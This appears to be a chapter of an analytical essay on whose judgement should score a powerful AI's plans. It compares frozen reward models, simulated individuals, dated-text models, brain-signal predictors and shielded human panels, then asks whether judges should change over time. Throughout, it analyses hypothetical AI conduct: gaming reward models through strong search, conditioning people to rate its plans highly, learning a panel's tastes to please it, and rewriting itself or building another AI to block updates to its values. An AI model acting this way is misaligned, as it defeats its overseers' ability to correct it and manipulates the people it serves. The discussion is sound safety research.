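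Other researchers have tried relying less strictly on the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies systems that control robots from camera images and plain-language instructions. The researchers drew one of 75 candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This helped modestly, but no single setting worked best for every measure and every kind of error. Another method combines several reward models that make different mistakes. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. If all the models learned from the same raters, they will share those raters' mistakes.

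Designers can also look for the problem before relying on a predictor. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats errors among the top-scoring options as a warning sign. These errors matter because those are the options an AI will choose. A predictor could be accurate for 999 options out of 1,000 and still fail if it gives the remaining one the highest score. But the check requires independent knowledge of how good the top options are, and when the options are futures, this means asking people again.

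The second remedy that Marklund and colleagues suggest, learning people's preferences while the AI runs, has the same drawback. It could correct the predictor's errors, but it would also let the AI influence people and then benefit from their later ratings, which freezing the predictor had prevented. Designers therefore have to choose between a fixed predictor that fails under pressure and living judges whom the AI can influence, unless they can find living judges beyond its reach.

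### Simulating particular people

A reward model usually averages its raters' judgements. Researchers can also simulate each person separately, which preserves disagreements and lets designers decide how to combine the judgements. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test. The paper has since been revised to use newer models. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Participants then answered a long survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later.

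The main simulations used an existing language model without further training. The researchers gave the model a person's transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's answers to the questions it had to predict, then compared its answers with the real ones.

| Method | Matching answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
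| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation matched participants' answers 72.8 per cent of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Somebody who knows nothing about a participant can reach 59.3 per cent by giving the most common answer. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is still impressive for two hours of talk and a questionnaire, and payments to participants came to only about $63,000.

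Attitudes were easier to predict than conduct. In the economic games, where participants decided how far to share or to trust, the fullest simulations were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulated people also reacted too strongly in the experiments, with effects typically about five times as large as the real ones. An AI that used a simulation to predict how a judge would respond to a briefing would overestimate the briefing's effect if the simulation overreacted to new facts.

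Hibbard's basic score uses only the average over many judges, so errors about individuals might partly cancel. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts how groups answer surveys, without interviewing anybody. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, with half credit where it predicted no difference. But errors that the simulated people share do not cancel. In the study by Park and colleagues, the simulations' average answers differed from the real averages by 0.16 standard deviations, and the simulated population was less varied than the real one.

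A model can also learn from people's choices instead of their words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes a description of an experiment and predicts what a participant will do next, and for most of the experiments it did this better than specialised psychological models. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that such a model could probably fit almost any data with regular patterns.

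An AI that only needs a verdict could rely on a model that doesn't capture how people reach their judgements, as long as its predictions stayed accurate. They might not stay accurate for a society of uploads, which is very unlike a psychology experiment. There is more reason to trust a model in such an unfamiliar case if it captures how people weigh reasons than if it captures only patterns in their past choices. And if people in an experiment regularly misjudge probabilities, a perfect predictor of their choices will reproduce those errors, even though the participants might want their judge to avoid them.

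Park and colleagues had each participant talk to an AI for two hours before answering the questions that served as the standard. The AI interviewer wasn't meant to persuade anyone, and it may have had no effect on their answers. But much shorter conversations changed people's opinions in the persuasion experiments, so designers who want judges not influenced by AI would do better to use human interviewers. The simulation itself is also a concern, because a language model fills in whatever the person didn't mention.

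### Judges from old text

A language model trained only on books, newspapers and other documents from before a certain date can't have learned from anything that AI did to people later. Training first teaches the model to predict the next word, so at that stage it produces more text in the same style. Further training enables it to answer questions, and designers could then ask it to compare outcomes.

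*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model about half that size, on texts from 1700 to 1913. They then asked these two models and others about events before and after the models' cut-offs. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question.

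| Model | Correct answers on events before the cut-off | Correct answers on events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on this test | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column should be zero, and nearly is. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, leaks rose to at most 0.9 per cent. However, a model that answers few questions correctly about its own period would also answer few correctly about later events, even if information about those events had leaked into its training. The known leaks show how hard it is to enforce a cut-off. An earlier talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his presidency, and the larger one has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this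 to a publication that started before 1913 and continued afterwards, but was listed in the library's records under its first year.

Facts like these are easy to test for. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked in, which is harder to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. For a model meant to serve as a moral standard, leaked values matter more than leaked facts.

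Modern influence can also enter through conversational training. For talkie, the researchers started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar old books, but then used one modern AI to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version talked in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in their training data to come from the old document it was based on, apart from common words such as "the". But a modern AI still wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples.

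Even a model with no leaks might be a poor judge. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it mostly reflects writers whose books Harvard kept. Letting those writers decide the future of everyone alive now would be strange, and many of them held views about race and women that would make their verdicts horrifying. A later cut-off avoids much of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a family of models with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024, which researchers built to keep the outcomes being forecast out of the training data. Text up to 2021 would include most of the moral arguments people make today and little written by chatbots, though it would still reflect any effect recommendation algorithms had already had on people's opinions.

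Such a model predicts what somebody might have written, which can differ a lot from what an unaltered brain would conclude on seeing a future. If the future depends on something nobody discussed before the cut-off, somebody has to explain it to the model. That explanation would be written after the cut-off, possibly by the AI whose plan the model is judging.

### Reading the verdict from the brain

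Brain recordings could bypass what people say or write. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses scalp electrodes to measure tiny voltage changes produced by large groups of brain cells. When somebody sees a mistake, their brain involuntarily produces a characteristic response called an error-related potential. A program trained to recognise this response can use it to guide a machine's learning. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used such signals to help a robot arm learn to reach a target among obstacles. The arm learned faster than it did with sparse rewards alone, though its final success rate depended on how much weight the researchers gave the signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many earlier systems of this kind needed calibration for each user.

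An AI searching through millions of futures couldn't record a person's brain response to each one. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by predicting the response. The researchers recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and kept the data of 20, after excluding those who got motion sickness or weren't engaged enough. In one task, the car in front braked at unpredictable moments, and the researchers recorded a brain wave that peaks about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They sorted the trials into strong and weak responses and trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road which response a scene would produce. A simulated self-driving car then learned to drive with a penalty for scenes where the network predicted a strong response. The researchers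 report that this made the car better at avoiding collisions.

A model trained on brain recordings is a reward model with brain responses in place of ratings, so a thorough search can exploit its errors, as it can with any other reward model. One advantage over ratings is that politeness can't suppress an involuntary response. In the choice blindness experiments, people's pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing about the swap, so a brain recording might recover some of what people keep to themselves.

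The wave in the driving study, though, reflects surprise and difficulty, which usually mean danger in traffic but might mean almost anything in a judgement about the future. Somebody may be surprised to learn that a disease no longer exists, and an AI that tried to minimise this response could build a world in which nothing unexpected happens. The error signals are closer to an evaluation, but noticing that a robot arm has moved the wrong way is much simpler than deciding whether a society is just. Considered verdicts take time and draw on memory, argument and second thoughts, and these studies weren't designed to record them.

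### A panel of living people

Designers could try to keep some living people out of the AI's reach and ask them for fresh judgements about the particular futures it proposes. This panel would provide the independent check that frozen predictors need. Suppose a predictor searches a million futures and passes on the ten it rates highest, and 100 panellists rate each one. If each panellist's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors of the average have a standard deviation of only 0.02. If all ten futures were equally good, the panel would overrate the one it rated highest by about 0.03, compared with 0.24 for the predictor in the first table. If all ten were strange futures worth 0.1, the panel could reject the whole list. This helps only with faults that panellists can see. If a genocide were hidden so well that all of them missed it, averaging their ratings wouldn't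 remove the error.

Shielding the panel means controlling nearly everything that reaches it. Panellists would have to avoid chatbots, any news or films that an AI wrote or selected, and friends who repeat arguments they got from an AI. Their names would have to stay secret, since an AI that knew them could try to influence their families. Even then, the panel has to see the futures that the AI proposes, and an AI that learns the verdicts can gradually find out what kind of proposal pleases the panel, without talking to anybody. Designers could have people write the descriptions of these futures, and could tell the AI only the final decision, but the writers would then need the same protection as the panel.

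The direct cost seems affordable. If the 100 panellists each rate the same 20 futures a day for 250 days a year, they rate 5,000 futures. At an invented cost of $200 per person per day, this comes to $5 million a year, or $1,000 per future. Isolation is a greater problem, because after ten years without outside news the panellists might have developed odd values that nobody else shares. Short terms of service avoid this, but each new member then comes from a population that has been talking to AI.

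As chatbots spread, potential panel members uninfluenced by AI become scarcer and less typical. People who have never used a chatbot are probably older than average, or object to AI on principle. Suppose one in five older adults and one in a hundred younger ones have had no significant contact with AI. To find 140 older and 60 younger panellists, recruiters would have to screen about 700 older people and 6,000 younger ones, and the younger ones who qualified would be very unusual. Many of them would still have read emails and articles that others wrote with a chatbot's help.

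Using people who rely on different chatbots may not balance out the chatbots' influence. Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models are all closely related because they learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. Their users may therefore drift in similar directions.

Having new panellists spend half a year away from AI before they vote might help, because in the persuasion experiments most of the effect of a conversation with an AI had worn off some months later. Those experiments covered only single conversations about politics, though, and years of daily use may have more lasting effects. Designers could also collect ratings and interviews as early as possible and store them where no AI can edit them. Early ratings would be less influenced by AI, but they can't cover futures that nobody has thought of yet.

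| Source of judgement | Availability | Fidelity to unaltered people | Exposure to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | In wide use for chatbots; needs new ratings of futures | Good near its training data, poor under a strong search | Raters are exposed until the freeze; afterwards the AI can exploit errors |
| Simulations of individuals | Working for about 1,000 people | Good on survey attitudes, weak on choices with money; untested on strange futures | Interviews can influence people, and a language model fills the gaps |
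| Dated-text model | Several exist, with cut-offs from the 19th century to 2024 | Reflects authors, not the public; early cut-offs bring outdated values | Low for an early cut-off, apart from leaks and modern conversational training |
| Predictor from brain recordings | Small laboratory studies | Captures surprise and perceived errors, not considered verdicts | Politeness can't hide the signal; the AI can still exploit prediction errors |
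| Shielded panel | Possible now, but slow, and members are getting scarcer | Highest, until isolation changes the members | Low if the shield holds, except through the proposals themselves |

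## Should the judges stay fixed while humanity changes?

Early ratings go out of date. If an AI still follows ratings from 2026 a hundred years later, almost nobody who made them will be alive, and the people who live with the results may disagree with most of those ratings. Letting later people judge would solve this, but it could also give the AI a reason to change those people again.

### Three sets of people

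In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai compares three sets of people whose preferences an AI could serve. The function U(w), described earlier, counts everyone who exists in the resulting world, which rewards the AI for changing people. The alternatives are

U′(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who exist at the time of decision

U″(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who existed at time T₀

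where T₀ is a fixed date. Under U′ the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please, because they don't exist when it decides. But U′ changes whenever somebody is born or dies. An AI that can rewrite itself would foresee that its later decisions will serve other people, which is a loss by the standards of those it serves now. It can prevent the loss by adopting U″, with T₀ set to the present moment. Whoever happens to be alive that day then shapes the rest of history, and Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want that.

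Suppose an AI manages a country's food for two decades. At first, people see nothing wrong with livestock farming. Left to themselves, by the second decade they would come to care about the animals and want the farms closed. The AI has three possible plans. It can follow people's wishes as they change, keep the farms open by rewriting itself so that later wishes don't count, or spend the first decade conditioning people to love the cheapest food it can make. The ratings are invented.

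| Plan | First decade, rated by people at the time | Second decade, rated by first-decade people | Second decade, rated by people at the time | Total with fixed judges | Total with updated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people's wishes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Keep the farms open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Condition people | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If first-decade people judge both decades, keeping the farms open scores highest, which is why an AI using U′ has a reason to rewrite itself. If the people living in each decade judge that decade, and the AI foresees that the judges will change, conditioning scores highest. The designers presumably want the AI to follow people's wishes, but neither way of scoring favours that.

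One commenter objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself. U′ varies over time and U″ holds it constant, so an AI that really maximised U′ over time would have no reason to replace it with U″. This is correct if the AI cares about the score at each later moment, judged by the standards in force then. But the last column of the table gives that score, and an AI maximising it would keep updating and condition everybody.

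### Updating the judges by design

Hibbard wants to update the judges despite the risk, because he thinks never updating them would be worse. He expects people to become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and to regard it as a catastrophe if AI still runs the world by their old values. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run by the prejudices of past centuries. His acting agent, π_act, should therefore regularly relearn what people value and redefine its utility function, perhaps at every step. The list of judges could also change, with existing members deciding by consensus who else counts as human.

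He also proves that an agent with unlimited computing power that changes itself only for a strict improvement never chooses to change its utility function, because it judges the change by its present one. The theorem doesn't rule out updates that designers build in, because the agent doesn't choose those. But Hibbard admits that if an agent plans by today's values and its own definition will update them tomorrow, it may act to remove the update. In the example, this is the plan that keeps the farms open.

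The agent could avoid the conflict by never thinking about updates. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the agent that behaved well planned as though its reward function would never change. An AI like that would follow first-decade wishes, receive the update, and then follow the new ones. But it would have to be systematically wrong about its own future, which is awkward for a machine that people rely on for forecasts. It might also spend ten years building slaughterhouses, then close them as soon as the update arrived.

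Designers could instead compensate the AI for accepting the update. In the table, an update lowers the AI's score by first-decade standards from 1.4 to 1.2, so they could add 0.2 whenever one goes ahead. Dearnaley mentions an existing scheme that balances an AI's incentives this way to make it indifferent to correction. He notes a dispute about whether the AI would also look after the balancing mechanism. An AI that is exactly indifferent has no reason to sabotage an update or to stop anyone else from sabotaging it.

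### An agent that learns from its own record

Hibbard's own solution is what he calls a self-modelling agent. He designed it partly so that an AI with limited computing power could learn from experience how much extra power helps, since it can't calculate in advance what it would do with more. The agent keeps a record of its past actions and how well each turned out, and learns from that record to predict the score of its next action.

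An action's score is the value of everything that has happened since, as judged by people as they were just before the action. Later actions get their scores from later people, so the record already reflects changing judges. Hibbard argues that an agent trained on it will learn the updating procedure itself and won't treat updates as interference. But because people whom one action has changed will go on to score later actions, he sees an incentive to alter them. He adds a filter to remove it:

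δ(n) = V(n) − V(0)

V(0) is the value of events since the action, as judged by people just before it. V(n) is the value of the same events, as judged by people n steps later. If δ(n) is positive, people have come to rate the same events more highly, and the action's score may come from how it changed those people. An action that fails the filter gets a score of 0.

Hibbard offers three versions of the filter. The strictest allows no rise at any later time. The second allows rises if the average difference is zero or less. The third multiplies each difference by n before adding them, so later rises count more. The differences below are invented.

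| What happens after the action | δ at three later times | No rise at any time | Average not above zero | Later rises weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm turns into regret | +0.3, 0, −0.2 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Resistance turns into devotion | −0.3, 0, +0.2 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Schooling makes people value schools | 0, +0.1, +0.2 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
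| People become harder to please | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The filter would reject the conditioning plan, but every version of the filter also rejects schooling. This is a problem for Hibbard, who expects a good AI to improve people's education and hopes that this will bring their values closer together. The filter compares people before and after an action, but it should compare them with and without the AI's influence. Even if people would have come to like the result without that influence, their ratings rise and the AI's action scores 0. The filter also ignores harmful changes that leave people less satisfied.

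It doesn't reliably protect the updates either. Suppose the agent finds an action that would stop the judges from changing. People just before the action score it, and in the example they prefer the future where the farms stay open. People afterwards rate that future lower, 0.4 against 0.7, so δ is negative and the action passes every version of the filter. The agent may never discover this if its record contains nothing like such an action, but a capable agent could work it out.

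Hibbard would remove actions that directly edit the agent's program from its options. He concedes that a simple filter can't catch subtler, indirect routes, such as building another AI to do the editing, so designers must remove the agent's motive to make such edits. He has no proof that his design removes it in the real world. He claims only that the design makes failure less likely, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and reducing it.

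### Would fixed judges leave their descendants free?

Fixed judges don't have to impose their own tastes on everyone who comes later. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that many people alive now care about future people, and that an AI serving the present generation would take this into account. In the farming example, first-decade people might dislike the closure of the farms but also want their grandchildren to decide such things for themselves. If that wish adds more than 0.2 to their rating of a second decade in which people get their way, following people's wishes scores higher than keeping the farms open, even with the same judges.

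This is the simplest reply to the charge of lock-in, and it may be enough for most ordinary changes in taste and custom. It works better if the judges value their descendants' freedom and not only their satisfaction, since conditioning can make people satisfied without making them free. But freedom is harder to check, because an AI could steer a society with small, well-timed nudges while everyone in it appeared to choose freely.

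The reply also depends on who the judges are. The same commenter called future people lucky that the present generation has such preferences, assuming it gets its way. A generation of religious zealots might give its descendants no freedom to leave the faith, and an AI that followed that generation's wishes would enforce this. Even tolerant judges can only leave room for changes they can imagine tolerating. Someone in 1700 might have accepted new fashions in dress but still given a very low rating to a world where women vote.

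### A person who expects to change

People face a smaller version of this problem when a choice will change what they value. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. The police job offers little room for self-direction, and she would dislike it now, but research on people's values at work suggests police training would make her value conformity more. Her past and present selves rate the police job at 2, and the officer she would become rates it at 18. All her selves rate the conservation job at 6.

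If every self has equal weight, the police job has the highest average, about 7.3. Pettigrew objects that equal weights too often favor changing one's values to suit one's circumstances. In his harshest example, someone could reduce the oppression in her society, but she scores better if she learns to like it. An AI that conditions people to like their circumstances exploits equal weights in the same way.

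His remedy is to give a self less weight the more its values differ from one's present values, counting only values that matter to the choice. Aneri then joins the police only if her future self has more than a quarter of the weight. To apply the remedy to the farming example, suppose the first-decade judges and the people living in the second decade both rate that decade. The people living in it get half the weight if they changed on their own and a tenth if the AI conditioned them, and the judges get the rest. Following people's wishes then scores 1.35, keeping the farms open scores 1.25, and conditioning scores 0.79.

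The result depends on conditioned people being further from the original judges than people who changed on their own. That isn't guaranteed, because an honest moral awakening can take people as far as conditioning does. If designers measure distance from the latest judges, small changes can add up unnoticed, as they can with a baseline that is reset every day. If they always measure from the original judges, people a few centuries from now will have almost no weight, no matter how they came to hold their values.

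A story from Derek Parfit, which Pettigrew retells, seems to favour binding one's successors. A young Russian count who is due to inherit vast estates signs a document giving them to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel it, even if he asks. When he does ask, years later, Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an ethically important sense the older man is a different person and cannot release her from her promise to the younger one.

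But suppose the young count in Parfit's story had been a miser who made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and he later became generous. Far fewer readers would want her to enforce that promise, which suggests that the original story persuades partly because readers prefer the younger man's politics. Designers choosing whether to bind future generations can't tell whether those generations' values will be better or worse than today's.

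Pettigrew also considers whether changing one's preferences is irrational in itself. Someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon may pay for a ticket to the first, then pay again to switch, when she could have had the second ticket for free. He replies that no fixed set of preferences would serve her better in every situation she might meet. If that is right, an AI with changing judges isn't defective merely because somebody could exploit it. But changing the judges would still make things worse by the AI's present standards, so it would still have a reason to prevent the change.

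An earlier blog post by Pettigrew, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, instead separates kinds of value. In one case, you love Disney's water parks and can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but you know you will have lost interest by then. Pettigrew says you shouldn't join, because what matters is how much you will enjoy the visit. In another, you expect to become illiberal about immigration and can decide now what the policy will be in twenty years. Here you should follow your present views, because you regard the later ones as wrong. Friendships and careers fall in between. Both present and future values count, because people care about having friendships and careers in their lives even when they aren't enjoying them.

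An AI designed along these lines would update its judges' tastes in food and music but keep the present generation's moral convictions. This would prevent the AI from corrupting people's morals for its own benefit, though it could still benefit from giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. It would also preserve the values that worry Hibbard, since people in past centuries held their prejudices as moral convictions. The man in the immigration case expects his views to get worse, but many people hope their descendants' morals will be better than their own.

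### Slowing the drift or anchoring it

Another compromise is to average people's values over a long period, so that a sudden change in them can't quickly take over the AI's goals. Dearnaley objects that this only delays the problem. Suppose the AI uses an average over the past 40 years and conditions everybody at once. An honest policy scores 0.7 a year. The original people would rate the conditioned world at 0.1 and the conditioned people rate it at 1.0, so its yearly score climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 as the old values drop out of the average. After 40 years the AI's total score is 6 points lower than under the honest policy. It then gains 0.3 a year relative to that policy and is ahead from year 60 onwards. An AI that discounted the future heavily would stay honest, but Hibbard wants π_act to discount it very little.

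Dearnaley has a similar worry about unplanned drift. Suppose a society's values move one unit a year in a random direction. After 10,000 years they will typically be about 100 units from where they started. If the steps were half as large, drifting that far would typically take four times as long. If something also pulls the values back each year by 1 per cent of their distance from the start, they typically stay about 7 units away. He concludes that only an anchor can keep values within a range that people today would recognise as human.

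He considers anchoring the AI to the values people held just before the arrival of superintelligent AI, but finds this presumptuous, since later generations may well consider us unenlightened. Anchoring it to everyone who has ever lived would be less presumptuous, but only about one in fourteen of those people is alive today, so the average would mostly reflect views from before modern science. He also imagines simulating many slightly different histories, discarding those that end in disaster, and asking what people in the rest would think of ours. But if all those societies used the same method, they would start to converge, and their opinions would no longer be independent.

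He tentatively proposes that an AI follow the values people hold at the time, except those that result from damage such as addiction or deception. Where these values leave a choice open, the AI would follow people's evolved instincts, such as liking happy children, kittens and gardens. Genetic changes to people's values would count only if they passed the stone-tools test described earlier, and changes made by implants would never count.

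This lets the anchor move to some extent. Dearnaley imagines editing people's genes so that they can dehumanise an enemy only after clear evidence that the enemy did it first. He expects people with this trait to compete successfully with unedited rivals, so he would count their more peaceful values as valid. Removing the capacity altogether would fail his test, because groups without it would lose wars to unedited groups on the savannah. That is the better change, so it is strange that it should count for less for this reason.

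He acknowledges that any anchor would last only because the AI would defeat descendants who tried to remove it, so people who died long before would hold a permanent veto. But he compares having no anchor to playing Russian roulette for ever with humanity's future, and says he can't see a rational way to choose between the two.

His later proposal to ground values in evolutionary psychology makes the choice less stark. He treats the ability to reflect on values and change them as an evolved human trait, so a fixed description of human nature would permit some moral change. It could also include conditional values. For instance, if people who grow up in dangerous times reliably care more about social cohesion, the standard would include that rule instead of a fixed balance between cohesion and freedom. But he says evolved values leave many questions open, and whether to close the farms may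 well be one of them. An AI could still steer people on those questions, so this approach needs some other protection against manipulation.

### Who gets no vote?

One commenter under Wei Dai's post argued on purely practical grounds that the designers should average over everyone they can easily trade with, because cooperation makes the project more likely to succeed. A real list of judges might well come about this way. It would exclude anyone who has nothing to offer the designers or can't bargain, including people not yet born, animals, and perhaps many of the poor.

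People born after the list of judges is drawn up count only as far as the judges care about them. Adding them at birth gives them a say, but if the AI expects its later scores to come from the new list, it can gain by influencing who is born. Wei Dai mentions an approach by Robin Hanson that takes account of past, future and merely possible people, but it needs a rule for weighting them. Giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function leaves no overall preference, because each function has an opposite that cancels it out.

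Animals can't give a number from 0 to 1 when asked. In Hibbard's design, parents and guardians answer for small children, and designers could also appoint guardians for animals. The designers would then have to decide how many votes a shed of 20,000 chickens gets. One vote per chicken would let their guardians outvote a town, while no votes would leave the chickens dependent on the townspeople's sympathy. Dearnaley would give moral weight only to intelligent species that evolved, which leaves out nearly all animals.

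Guardians could also answer for adults who can't express a judgement, such as some people with severe dementia, though the guardians may report their own wishes instead. People with unusual brains who can answer may be too few to affect the result. Some deaf people, for example, regard deafness as part of a culture and not as an illness, but if they make up one judge in a thousand, they can barely change the average. If the AI then ensures that no more deaf children are born, a list of judges that changes with the population will eventually contain nobody who objects from experience. A fixed list would keep their objection but give it the same small weight.

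People who choose enhancement would lose influence under several of these rules. Dearnaley would ignore any values that came from their implants, even if they had thought carefully before getting the implants. Under Hibbard's rule, the existing judges would decide whether enhanced people still counted as human, so the first enhanced people would need the approval of people who had refused the same change. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a company that sold implants could otherwise use them to gain votes for the future it preferred. But a rule that takes away people's votes when they improve their memory would discourage them from doing so, even if the improvement didn't affect their values.

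Uploaded people could also be copied, and if each copy gets a full vote, one person who makes a million copies can outvote a city. Dearnaley suggests making copying expensive or having all the copies share one vote. Sharing works while the copies still agree with one another. After fifty years apart, they might be as different as siblings, and each could reasonably ask for a separate vote.
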